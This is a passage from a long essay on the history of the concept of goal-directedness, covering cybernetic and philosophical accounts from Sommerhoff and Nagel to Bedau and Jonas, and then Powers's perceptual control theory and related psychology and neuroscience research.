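The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a better test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit, but if it stops, the present value of the food must have played some part in the pressing. The experimenter observes only behaviour but uses it to infer an internal state.

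The other problem is the word "represent". It seems natural to say that a thermostat's dial represents a temperature, but more controversial to say that something in a tadpole's genes represents the adult frog. If anything that helps to fix where a process ends counts as representing that end, then the shape of a bowl represents the place where a marble will come to rest, and the marble has a goal.

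### The pendulum and the marble

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if flicked away. A pendulum also returns to rest. Both pass Ashby's test of displacing a system and watching where it goes, but hardly anyone believes they have goals. Bedau calls the task of excluding such things "the equilibrium problem". Perry had seen the difficulty by 1917, when he published *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. Rest catches our attention because it is so unlike motion, but the laws that bring a body to rest also determine every earlier moment of its path, so we have no more reason to say it moves for the sake of resting than for the sake of any point on the way.

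One can accept that the marble is goal-directed, as Ashby was prepared to accept of the pendulum. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that nearly every process would then be goal-directed, and the term would be useless for distinguishing between them. One can also say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau objects that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring very much about a marble does not give it a goal.

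Most philosophers who sympathised with cybernetics looked for a further property of the system itself. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, places Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Nagel among those who hoped to replace teleological terms with non-teleological ones. Sommerhoff's proposal, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), was the most mathematical. Take an anti-aircraft gun. The plane's course at the moment of aiming affects where the plane will be some seconds later, and through the predictor it also affects where the shell will be. Let c be the plane's course, E(c) the plane's later position and R(c) the shell's. The gun is directed at hitting the plane if

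R(c) = E(c)

for a whole range of courses c, although R and E could easily have differed. Sommerhoff called this "directive correlation". Nothing has to correct the shell in flight, so his definition includes the snake's strike, which the stricter definition of 1943 leaves out.

The words "could easily have differed" are meant to exclude the marble. Without the predictor, the gun could point anywhere, whatever course the plane flew. But when a marble lies two centimetres up the side of a bowl, the laws of mechanics allow only one force pushing it back, so there is no possible mismatch to prevent.

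Braithwaite's account of goal-directed behaviour in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) relied on plasticity. He called a system plastic if it would reach its goal under more than one set of outside conditions. Plasticity explains why teleological explanations are useful. From a pigeon's past flights we can estimate the range of places from which it will get home, and so predict its return from a new one without knowing how it navigates. But a marble released in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points, so plasticity alone does not distinguish goal-directed systems from the marble.

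Nagel combined the two ideas. In his account, behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts to things that would otherwise stop it from reaching the goal. His example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. After heavy sweating, both changes reverse. To exclude the marble, he required the variables to be independent, so that the value of one at any moment did not limit the values the others could have at that moment.

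Bedau tested several readings of this last requirement. If a system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob hung above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Neither pendulum seems to have a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum with the magnet, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

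Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones would exclude nearly everything that has a goal, because goal-directed systems work by matching the correction to the disturbance. Nagel therefore required only that the forces be independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about. He pointed out that when a Watt governor is disconnected from its engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. Bedau answered that a bowl can be dismantled too, and that nothing pushes the marble back once the bowl is smashed.

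He also considered the suggestion that pendulums are too simple to have goals. He imagined one with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the band's temperature and therefore its length. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the pendulum seems no closer to having a goal.

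These examples work better against definitions that count variables or measure complexity than against a definition in terms of control. Nothing in Bedau's pendulums registers how far the bob is from the bottom and uses that to release energy from elsewhere. Even the electromagnet's current does not depend on the bob's position. In a steam engine, by contrast, the governor's weights respond to the speed and admit the steam that does the work. So all his pendulums fail the 1943 requirements that the behaviour be active and that the error control it.

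These criteria may also count other things as goal-directed. About two billion years ago, groundwater seeped into a rich uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, and made a nuclear chain reaction possible. The heat boiled the water away, which stopped the reaction, and when the rock had cooled, the water returned and the reaction started again. The deposit supplied its own energy, and its output controlled that supply through a separate variable, the amount of water. Nothing at Oklo measured an error, but that may not rule the deposit out, because a Watt governor has no separate comparator either. Most people would still say that the deposit had no goal.

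### What does the marble lack?

Bedau thought that cybernetic accounts of goals left out benefit. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling in a bowl need not be good for anything. He tested this by adding a benefit without changing how the marble moves. If a creature keeps its balance using an organ in which a small hard ball settles at the bottom of a cup, the ball moves as the marble did, but it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. The same is true if people use a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is steady.

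In both cases the marble has also become part of something more complicated, but Bedau argues that the complexity does not make the difference. His example is a solar system with many planets, moons and comets, which may contain a simple equilibrium system but has no goal anywhere in it.

He says that something benefits a thing, by definition, only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever anyone else may want from it. Water benefits a plant in this sense, although a plant presumably has no attitude to water. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs a steady supply of water to last, but the water does not benefit it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

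Harmful goals are difficult for this account. A moth that circles a lamp until it is exhausted gains nothing. Bedau could reply that steering by distant lights normally benefits moths, so the benefit belongs to the kind of behaviour and not to each instance. He would need a similar answer for an automatic heater that keeps working in a house whose owners have died. He claims only that value is "at least part" of what equilibrium systems lack. Even so, his proposal gives up the hope of defining goals by measurement alone, and anyone who thinks that values exist only in the minds of observers will have to say the same of goals. Bedau accepts this. He claims that goals and values go together, whether they exist in observers' minds or outside them.

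In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea looked for the answer in a system's surroundings. He proposed that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure that guides it without fixing every step. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, moves within a gradient of sugar concentration that rises towards the source and extends far beyond the bacterium on every side. When the bacterium tumbles off course, it is still inside the gradient, which can turn it back. The size of the larger structure therefore explains both persistence and plasticity. Holt's imaginary swimmer fits this description well.

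McShea's account seems to count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, since the bowl surrounds the marble and turns it back from every side. One can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the marble has very little of it because it has so little freedom in the bowl. A salmon seeking a stream that has dried up is a harder case, because no scent spreads from the stream to guide it. For human beings, McShea places the larger structure inside the head, where our wants surround and steer our more specific thoughts. This accounts for people who search for things that do not exist, but it makes his account look more like those that put the goal inside the system.

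In *The meaning and origin of goal-directedness* (2022), Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, describes a goal as an *attractor*, a state or set of states towards which a system moves from all the states around it. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble rolling inside it, but Heylighen also requires that the attractor be far from equilibrium, so that the system has to keep acting, and using energy, to stay there. By this definition, a living body that burns food to stay near 37 °C in a cold room has a goal. A corpse in the same room does not, because it cools to room temperature and stays there without doing anything.

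This definition is a clear improvement on stability alone, and it needs neither a representation nor a benefit. But Bedau's whirlpool lasts only while water flows through it, and it forms again if someone stirs it. To exclude the whirlpool, "acting" has to mean more than using energy. If "acting" means responding to a disturbance by opposing it, the definition comes close to the error-control of 1943, and the uranium at Oklo becomes a problem again.

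### Serving an end and having one

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a thermostat has no goal. A torpedo that follows a ship serves the end of the people who launched it, but it does not have that end itself, any more than a hammer has the end of driving nails. Feedback makes the torpedo a more versatile tool, but in Jonas's view it does not give the torpedo purposes of its own.

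Jonas's argument depends on need, which he thought the cyberneticians had left out of their account of animals. They described sensing and moving as joined by feedback. In an animal, he said, need also connects the two. A fox that sees a rabbit runs after it because it has to eat. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps its own processes going, and it can fail. The fox therefore has something at stake in the chase, unlike a torpedo pursuing its target.

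Nahas defends a related position, drawn from several mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers. He thinks that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. He connects this with an older distinction between extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from the person who made it or uses it, and intrinsic purpose, such as that of an organism, which grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity.

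A defender of the 1943 paper could accept much of this and still call the goal the torpedo's own, because the torpedo's error controls its movements. Jonas would say the goal is not the torpedo's own, because the torpedo does not care whether it hits its target. Both can be right, since they mean different things by "own", but the dispute is more than verbal. The 1943 paper claimed to have recovered the concept of purpose for science, and if purposes have to matter to someone, it recovered only part of that concept.

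Whether something has a goal does not depend on where the goal came from. A daughter may want to be a doctor only because her parents brought her up to want it, but she still wants it. Likewise, the fact that engineers gave the torpedo its target does not show that it has no goal, so Jonas's case has to rest on need.

Bacteria need sugar, and they keep themselves going in the way Jonas describes, but it is far from obvious that anything matters to them. Bedau would say that sugar is in a bacterium's interest whether or not it has any feelings about it. If that is enough for having a goal, Jonas has found a real difference between organisms and most machines, one that later writers on self-maintaining organisms examined closely. If feeling is also required, then having a goal requires a mind, and plants and bacteria no more have goals than the torpedo does.

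### Is feedback necessary?

All these critics took it for granted that they could recognise feedback when they saw it. William Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of "Feedback"* (1971), argued that it is surprisingly hard to say what counts. The pendulum shows why. For small swings its acceleration is

−kx − cv,

where x is its distance from the bottom, v its speed, k a number that depends on gravity and the length of the string, and c the friction. Now take an autopilot that turns a ship in proportion to its heading error and eases off as the ship swings back. If x is the heading error and v the rate at which it changes, the equation has exactly the same form. One could draw the pendulum as a loop, in which position affects force, force affects speed, and speed affects position.

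So one cannot tell from the equation alone which of the two has feedback; one has to look at the parts. An engineer can disconnect the compass from the rudder and leave both in working order, but she cannot cut any link between a pendulum's position and the pull of gravity along its path. Nagel made roughly this point about the governor. If goals are defined by feedback, then whether a system has a goal depends on how it is built, even before anyone asks whether the goal is stored inside it.

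Some biologists gave feedback a smaller part. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for the goal-directedness of living things, to separate it from the idea that evolution follows a plan. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr took up the word and in 1974 defined a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He meant mainly the instructions in DNA, which he believed natural selection had produced. He added that experience can modify the program in some animals. Nahas writes that Pittendrigh and Mayr both acknowledged a large debt to cybernetics, but that neither kept what was most distinctive about it.

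Mayr allowed that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but he thought it only made the process more precise. In his view, the process gets its goal from the program that starts it. This explains how the snake's strike can be goal-directed even though nothing corrects it on the way. It also explains how the salmon's journey can have a goal even if the stream is gone. The program exists before the journey begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

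Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex also runs on a program, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He also complained that we judge an animal's goals by watching it, without seeing its program. Okasha rightly finds the second complaint weak, because how we recognise a thing is a different question from what makes it that thing. People recognised gold, for example, long before they knew about atoms. Okasha's own, more serious worry is that conditions around a cell often affect which genes are active in it, so the genome is a poor match for a fixed list of instructions that sets the process going.

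Larry Wright avoided programs and feedback alike. According to *Explanation and Teleology* (1972), a creature does B for the sake of G if two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Past cases can supply the tendency, as they did for Thorndike's cats, so the explanation involves no backward causation. Wright's second condition also rules out the pendulum. A pendulum without friction would begin its swing in the same way but never come to rest, so the tendency of swinging to bring a pendulum to rest does not explain why it swings. The account still covers a salmon that never reaches the stream where it hatched, because it swims upriver as a result of the tendency of swimming upriver to bring salmon to their home streams.

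Wright also distinguished goals from functions. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they move to keep the light around them constant, which Wright took to be their goal. He thought the function of the movement was to maintain their supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but says the main benefit is probably avoiding predators. The lamp experiment is cybernetic because the experimenter disturbs a variable and sees whether the animal restores it. It cannot show why natural selection favoured plankton that do this. Some things, such as a stag's antlers, have a function but no goal.

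Wright's account has more difficulty with actions that don't work. People have danced to bring rain. Dancing does not tend to bring rain, so his first condition fails, yet rain was clearly the dancers' goal, and for that they only had to believe that dancing would help. Andrew Woodfield built his account on such cases. In *Teleology* (1976) he argued that our core concept of a goal is of something an agent wants, and that we extend it to other things if an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces their behaviour. This revives Taylor's 1950 definition but leaves more room for animals and machines.

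Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole. Something in its genes helps turn it into a frog, but he could see no useful sense in which those genes resemble a desire. The reply is convincing for tadpoles, but it leaves open whether Woodfield should have included them, or whether calling their development goal-directed was only a figure of speech.

Okasha takes this last possibility seriously. Psychologists have found that people, from an early age, tend to see purposes where there are none. A growing embryo, a migrating salmon and a person writing an article may have little in common except that all three remind us of someone trying to do something. People do not even show Nagel's persistence very reliably, since they often change their minds or give up. Okasha thinks goal-directedness could still be real and unified if all these processes depend on an inner representation of their goal,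 but he is unsure that they do.

To support his doubt, he observes that how a tadpole becomes a frog, how a salamander regrows a leg and how a salmon finds its stream have quite different explanations, and that understanding one does not help us understand the others. That may be true of those three, but understanding one system with a feedback loop can help us understand others that have one. What engineers learned about gain and delay in governors also applies to ships and telephone amplifiers, and may help to explain purpose tremor.

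## Goals as reference values in psychology, from 1960

Philosophers came to place the goal inside the organism because of counterexamples such as the salmon whose stream has dried up. Psychologists reached the same idea through engineering. In 1960, two groups of researchers in the United States published theories of human behaviour in which a goal is an internal standard against which people compare what they perceive.

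### Hammering a nail

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed replacing the reflex arc with a unit of behaviour they called the TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". A person tests whether things are as they should be. If they are not, the person acts to change them and tests again. When the test succeeds, the person exits the unit and moves on.

*Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises the classic example of hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the nail is flush with the surface. If its head sticks up, he hammers, and hammering includes a second test, whether the hammer is up. If the hammer is down, he lifts it. Once it is up, he strikes and then checks the nail again. He may need two blows in pine and six in oak, but he does not have to know the number beforehand, because he stops when the nail is flush.

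One unit can therefore contain others. The unit that tests the nail has hammering as its operation, and hammering consists of two smaller units, one for lifting the hammer and one for striking the nail. Miller and colleagues called a hierarchy of this kind a "Plan" if it can "control the order in which a sequence of operations is to be performed". *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter that quotes their definition, gives a second example, sawing a board by pulling an arm back and pushing it forward until the board is in two pieces. Sawing the board might itself be one operation in a plan for building a shelf.

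The arrows in a TOTE diagram represent control, or which operation comes next, rather than energy or nerve impulses. Miller and colleagues were thinking of computer programs, and they wrote thirteen chapters before they turned to the brain. Their approach invited an objection that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had raised in 1949 against mental explanations in general. If hammering consists of smaller acts with their own goals, those acts need explaining too, and so on without end. The textbook's answer is that each unit must be simpler than the one that contains it, until a physical mechanism can carry it out. The float in a lavatory cistern is one such mechanism, so the series can end, but nobody in 1960 could describe the mechanisms at the lowest level of the carpenter's plan.

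The TOTE also has no equivalent of gain, because its test gives a yes or no answer rather than the size of the error. It therefore doesn't capture how a carpenter hits a nail harder when more of it sticks out. The unit suits jobs with separate steps and a definite end better than it suits steering a car, where the driver corrects continuously and there is no final test. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi later based a general theory of goals on the state that the TOTE tests for.

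### Controlling what one perceives

The other group consisted of two physicists and a clinical psychologist, who had worked together at a veterans' hospital in Chicago. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) described a person as a hierarchy of feedback loops that all work at once. William Powers, one of the physicists, developed the theory further in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The theory's supporters now call it *perceptual control theory*.

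Their main claim is that organisms control what they perceive, not what they do. To control something, in this sense, is to keep it close to a reference value despite disturbances. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, gives the example of a driver who keeps to 65 miles an hour. She presses the pedal harder when the road climbs and eases off when it descends. Someone who knows her speed can work out when she will arrive but not how much fuel she will use, because her fuel use has to vary to keep her speed constant. Strictly speaking, she controls the reading on the speedometer. If it reads 5 miles an hour too high, she will drive at 60 without noticing.

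Powers thought that psychologists had missed this partly because they misread Wiener. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) reproduced a diagram from Wiener's *Cybernetics* in which an arrow labelled "input" enters the comparator from outside. The arrow represents the reference value, which enters from outside only because engineers build machines for people to use, but psychologists naturally took it to be a stimulus. People have no equivalent of a thermostat's dial that somebody else can turn. A driver sees a speed-limit sign just as she sees everything else on the road, and she may slow down, ignore it or speed up.

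In the 1943 paper, the goal was usually something an observer could point to, such as a torpedo's collision with a ship. Powers located the goal in the nervous system, as a signal that specifies what the organism is to perceive. An observer therefore has to work out what the goal is, and may get it wrong. In a laboratory tracking task, for example, the experimenter measures "error" from the mark on the screen, but the person holding the stick may have decided to keep the cursor a centimetre to the left of it.

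### Keeping a car in its lane

Powers and colleagues proposed that reference values are set inside the person, not by someone outside, and that each loop gets its reference value from the output of a higher loop. They wrote that a second-level loop sends down "not a muscular force, but a goal".

Suppose a driver wants to stay in the middle of her lane on a straight motorway, and a gust of wind pushes the car 40 centimetres to the right. The highest of three loops compares where she sees the car with where she wants it, and sets a new reference value for the second loop, a heading of perhaps 1 degree to the left. The second loop compares this with the direction the car is pointing, and sets a reference value for the third, a steering wheel position of 3 degrees to the left. The third loop compares this with the position of the wheel as she feels it in her hands, and her arm muscles move the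 wheel until the two agree.

As the car swings to the left, the error in its direction shrinks, and the reference value for the wheel returns towards the centre. As the car approaches the middle of the lane, the reference value for its direction returns towards straight ahead, so the driver straightens up without planning to. If the wind blows steadily, the car has to keep pointing slightly into it, so the reference value for direction stays a little to the left. If a rut twists the wheel, the lowest loop resists before the car changes direction. Sperry's autopilot for ships had two of these levels.

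When a higher loop changes a lower loop's reference value, the lower loop has no disturbance to counteract. The higher loops could in principle act on the muscles directly, but each loop would then counteract the others' effects as disturbances, and the muscles would pull against one another.

A simple demonstration supports this. Cziko asks someone to hold an arm straight out in front and drop it as soon as she feels a push on the hand. When he pushes down, the arm first pushes back for a fraction of a second, although she intends to lower it. On Powers's account, the fast lower loop holds the arm in the old position until the slower higher loop has changed the reference value. Physiologists would expect much the same from a stretch reflex followed by a voluntary movement. The demonstration is good evidence for two loops that work at different speeds. But Powers eventually proposed eleven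 levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to a person's idea of who they are, and the evidence for the upper levels is much weaker.

Powers and colleagues also suggested that reference values are recordings of past perceptions. In their account, each loop stores its own perceptions, and a higher loop sets a lower loop's goal by reviving one of these recordings. Pursuing a goal therefore means recreating a past experience, or a combination of past experiences. If the revived recording also travels upwards in place of the present perception, the higher loop immediately registers its goal as satisfied. They used this to explain daydreaming and how people plan an action without carrying it out. The proposal was speculative, and they admitted that nobody understood how the recording worked.

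To explain learning, they added a separate system that compares states of the body, such as those that cause hunger, with genetically fixed reference values. When these states deviate from their reference values, the system changes connections in the hierarchy at random, and it changes them faster when the error is larger. Ashby's homeostat also searched at random, but it started only when a magnet passed its limit.

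### The tracking experiments

In his 1978 paper, Powers described six experiments with "practiced" subjects but did not say how many subjects took part. The subject sat in front of a screen and held a stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short horizontal bar, the cursor, moved up and down the screen against a grid of dots. A computer set the cursor's position sixty times a second by adding the stick's position to a slowly changing random number, the disturbance. The cursor was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. A run usually lasted a minute.

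In the first experiment the subject tried to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. It strayed from the row by only about 2 per cent of the full scale on average, and the hand's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second, the subject chose some other height and kept the cursor there just as well. In the third, the subject moved the cursor in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance began, the subject still saw the cursor move in the intended rhythm, but their hand movements became irregular.

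Across the experiments, the correlation between the hand and the disturbance was normally stronger than 0.99. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that one can calculate either variable exactly from the other with a straight-line formula, and 0 means that such a formula is no help.) The cursor's correlations with the hand and with the disturbance were both normally below 0.1. These results are strange if one thinks of the cursor as a stimulus and the hand's movement as a response. The subject's hand followed a disturbance that the subject could not see, and seemed unrelated to the cursor, the only source of information about that disturbance.

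Powers noted that the hand seemed to add up errors over time, as Maxwell's true governors do. This explains the weak correlations. Suppose the hand moves faster the further the cursor is from the line, and the disturbance rises and falls regularly. The table gives the positions, in millimetres, at four moments in one cycle.

| Moment | Effect of the disturbance | Effect of the hand | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
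| 1 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 2 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −100 | +100 | 0 |

At moments 1 and 3 the hand is in the same place, but the cursor is above the line at one and below it at the other. At moments 2 and 4 the cursor is in the same place, but the hand is at opposite extremes. So neither position predicts the other, and their correlation is exactly zero. The hand's correlation with the disturbance is almost −1, and the cursor's is about 0.03. The cursor does affect how fast the hand moves, but not where the hand is.

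A control loop therefore need not produce a weak correlation. In a room with proportional control, the heating depends directly on the present error, and without random variation the two would correlate perfectly. Good control always keeps errors small, however. Random variation, such as the unsteadiness of a hand, easily masks small errors, which weakens the correlation further.

Powers estimated that the loop needed a gain of at least 30 to match the data. With a gain that high, the loop can't be a series of turns in which the subject looks, makes a full correction, and looks again, because each correction would be 30 times too large and the errors would grow with each step. Powers showed that the calculation works if the hand covers only part of the distance at each step. With a gain of 30, the hand settles immediately if it covers 1/31 of the distance, and swings back and forth forever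 if it covers 2/31. A real hand never covers the whole distance at once, because muscles take time to move it. Someone steering a car perceives and acts at the same time, although a carpenter can pause between blows to look at the nail.

### What Powers thought psychologists had measured

The fourth experiment was Powers's main argument against stimulus-response research. He changed the link between the stick and the cursor so that the stick had up to three times as much effect far from the centre as near it. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the cursor stayed as steady as before. But a graph of the hand's position against the disturbance was now a curve instead of a straight line, and Powers could calculate the curve from the new link alone. A researcher who took the disturbance for a stimulus might have published the curve as a law of human behaviour, even though the link had produced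 it. Powers called this mistake the *behavioural illusion*.

Powers thought the illusion also affected research on animals. If a rat has to press a lever n times for each pellet and keeps its food supply constant, it must press twice as often when the experimenter doubles n. If the experimenter adds free pellets, the rat should press less. Both things happen, and a behaviourist would describe them as effects of a reinforcement schedule on behaviour. Powers explained them using the arithmetic of the apparatus and only one fact about the rat, which is how much food it tries to get. His explanation works over a limited range, since rats on very demanding schedules slow down and may stop pressing. Powers acknowledged in a footnote that extreme effort would act as a disturbance.

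Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down", which goes too far. The illusion arises when someone controls a variable well and the researcher ignores the loop. The loop hardly matters in many experiments. When a person reads aloud a word flashed on a screen, for example, saying the word does not change what was on the screen. Even in tracking, the person's delays and remaining errors depend partly on their nervous system. Engineers had been measuring these delays and errors for years, but Powers deliberately left such measurements out. His argument is strongest against studies that treat the strength of a response as a property of the organism when the response also changes the stimulus.

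Later demonstrations also need caution. In a program by Powers, a person tries to keep a cursor steady against a disturbance. Anything that succeeds has to produce a mirror image of the disturbance, so a close match between a person and a simulation doesn't show that they work the same way. In one run, Cziko's hand movements correlated at 0.986 with those of a simulated control system. He calls this an extremely good fit, and correlations that high are rare in psychology. In another run, a person's hand movements correlated at −0.996 with the disturbance, so an inverted copy of the disturbance would have fitted that person at least as well as the simulation fitted Cziko. To test whether the simulation works as a person does, one has to compare the small errors that each leaves.

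### The test for the controlled variable

Everything a person does has many effects, most of them unintended. Someone who walks to a shop also wears out their shoes. Powers proposed a way to find out which effects matter to the person. The investigator guesses which variable the person is controlling, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the person did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the person is probably controlling it. The investigator should then check that the person can perceive the variable, because people can control only what they perceive.

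Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, applies the test to a soldier standing at attention with his arms at his sides. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should lift an arm to about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only 1 degree, the soldier is controlling its position. If an officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter, he still resists a brief push, but his arm drifts upwards over several seconds as the helicopter comes closer. If the pilot changes course, the arm follows, and the angle between the arm and the soldier's line of sight to the helicopter stays close to zero. So he also controls this angle, by changing the reference value for his arm's position.

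The fifth tracking experiment tested the method more strictly. The screen had four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and the stick moved all of them at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one cursor to keep still. Powers could identify it because it moved far less than it would have if the stick's movements had been unrelated to its disturbance. Covering that cursor with cardboard destroyed the subject's control, but covering the others made no difference. In the sixth experiment, subjects controlled relationships between cursors, such as the difference in height between two of them. Those two cursors wandered up and down together.

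The test gives the right result in some of the cases that troubled philosophers. A marble in a bowl fails it, because the marble moves exactly as far as one would predict from gravity and the slope of the bowl. The thermostat whose heater is too weak to reach its setting of 30 °C is a harder case. Powers defined the reference value as the level at which the system stops acting to change the variable. An investigator can therefore find the setting without looking at the dial, by adding a second heater and noting the temperature at which the thermostat turns its own heater off, which will be 30 °C.

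The test for the controlled variable works best when the investigator can calculate what would have happened without control, which is easy for arm movements but difficult for the goals of everyday life. Cziko imagines a Mr Smith who is walking down the street, perhaps for exercise, and suggests offering him a lift. If he accepts, he was probably not walking for exercise. If he refuses, he may want the exercise, or he may dislike getting into other people's cars. Several different disturbances would narrow the possibilities, but there may still be no single answer, since he may be going to buy a newspaper to check his investments, and checking them so that he can retire at sixty.

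### Carver and Scheier on self-regulation

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier brought Powers's hierarchy into personality psychology in the early 1980s and were interested in its upper levels. For example, someone may want to be considerate, and so to help a friend who is ill, which means cooking him dinner, which means chopping an onion. Carver and Scheier used "goal" for the standard at any of these levels. Altmann and Trafton, who study how people set goals aside and return to them, contrast this use with their own, in which a goal is a mental representation of an intention.

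A standard affects behaviour only if people compare themselves with it, and Carver and Scheier thought people do this more when their attention is on themselves. In an experiment Carver published in 1975, students believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. In front of a mirror, students who approved of physical punishment gave stronger shocks than students who disapproved of it. Without the mirror, the two groups hardly differed. This fits the idea that the mirror prompted a comparison, although the mirror may also have made the students want to look consistent. Carver did not measure an error or show that larger errors produce larger corrections, so his experiment supports a feedback loop much less directly than studies of tracking do.

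In 1990 Carver and Scheier extended the theory to feelings. They proposed a second loop that monitors how fast the first loop is reducing its error and compares that speed with the speed the person expects. Someone who has written a tenth of a book may feel cheerful because the work is going faster than planned, while someone on the last chapter may feel miserable because the work has stalled. The theory also predicts that people ahead of schedule will ease off. When progress stops, people try harder if they expect to succeed, and otherwise tend to give up the goal.

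Some standards are things to avoid, such as becoming like a parent one dislikes. Carver and Scheier described avoidance as positive feedback, which on its own would keep the person moving away without limit. They argued that the person eventually starts moving towards another goal.

### People who make their goals harder

A thermostat does not raise its own setting, but people often set themselves harder goals once they have reached the old ones. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, and Edwin Locke, whose research had shown that people usually perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones, thought control theory could not explain this. In a joint 2003 article, they argued that people motivate themselves by first creating a discrepancy between their goal and their current performance, then working to reduce it. If people only wanted to reduce errors, a runner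 who had just met her 50-minute target for 10 kilometres would have no reason to aim for 48, and a runner who missed the target could remove the error by choosing an easier one.

Defenders of control theory replied that a higher loop can create the error in a lower one. Suppose the runner wants to reach 45 minutes by the autumn. When she runs 50, she has met her present target, but she is still 5 minutes slower than she wants to be. The higher loop therefore changes her next target to 48. This creates an error of 2 minutes at the lower level, and by training to remove it she reduces the larger error. The driver's highest loop did the same when it changed the direction in which the car should point, which created an error for the second loop to correct. In 2010 Charles Scherbaum and Jeffrey Vancouver published a computer model in which a control system raises its own lower-level goals in this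 way.

One can invent a higher goal to explain any change in a lower one, but Powers's own test can guard against this. If the runner is training only to qualify for her club's team, she should stop lowering her target time when the club relaxes its standard to 50 minutes. If she carries on, qualifying was not her higher goal, or at least not her only one. Few studies of ambition have used a test like this. The reply also leaves the highest goal unexplained, because no loop above it can set its reference value.

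Bandura and Locke were also answering Vancouver's research on confidence. Bandura had long argued that people who believe in their ability perform better. Vancouver reasoned that someone who overestimates their progress will perceive a smaller error and try less hard. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported that raising students' confidence at the code-breaking game Mastermind made them do worse in the next game. Bandura and Locke thought the task was artificial and cited many studies with the opposite result. Many of those studies compared different people, and confident people may do better because they are more skilled. In 2013 Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo combined studies that followed the same people over time. Past performance predicted confidence fairly well, but once they allowed for people's general improvement, confidence hardly predicted later performance. This weakens Bandura's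 case for confidence but doesn't settle whether people work by reducing errors.

### Looking for reference values in the brain

Perceptual control theory still has its best evidence in tracking, but it also has a serious rival there. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that the nervous system corrects only those deviations that interfere with the task, and weighs accuracy against effort. For example, someone reaching to touch a long line on a table corrects errors that would make the finger miss the line, but lets the landing point vary along it. Powers could say that such a person controls only the distance from the finger to the line. Both theories assume that people use feedback, so showing that they do does little to distinguish the theories. They differ more clearly over whether people accept a larger error when correcting it takes more effort, and over how people choose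 among movements that would all succeed.

Henry Yin, a neuroscientist at Duke University, has adopted Powers's theory and argues that neuroscientists have been slow to explain behaviour because they treat it as the end of a chain from stimulus to response. In 2015 he and his colleagues recorded from neurons in the substantia nigra pars reticulata of moving mice. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, send signals through this region to the areas that produce movement. The firing rate of most of these neurons rose and fell with the position of the mouse's head, either from side to side or up and down. Yin interprets the signals as reference values, which set the target head position for lower loops.

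The finding fits Powers's hierarchy, but a signal that matches the head's position could also be a perception of that position. When control is good, the reference value and the perception are nearly equal, so a correlation with position cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could tell them apart by pushing the head aside while recording the signal. A perception should change immediately, whereas a reference value should at first stay the same.

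## Who sets the goal: observers, designers and organisms, from 1968

Powers's hierarchy leaves open where the highest goal comes from. A person sets a thermostat's goal by turning the dial to 20 °C, but nobody sets a frog's goals this way. From the late 1960s, some cyberneticians argued that the frog's goals come from whoever describes it, while others looked for their source in how living things maintain themselves.

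### Pask and the goals one can ask about

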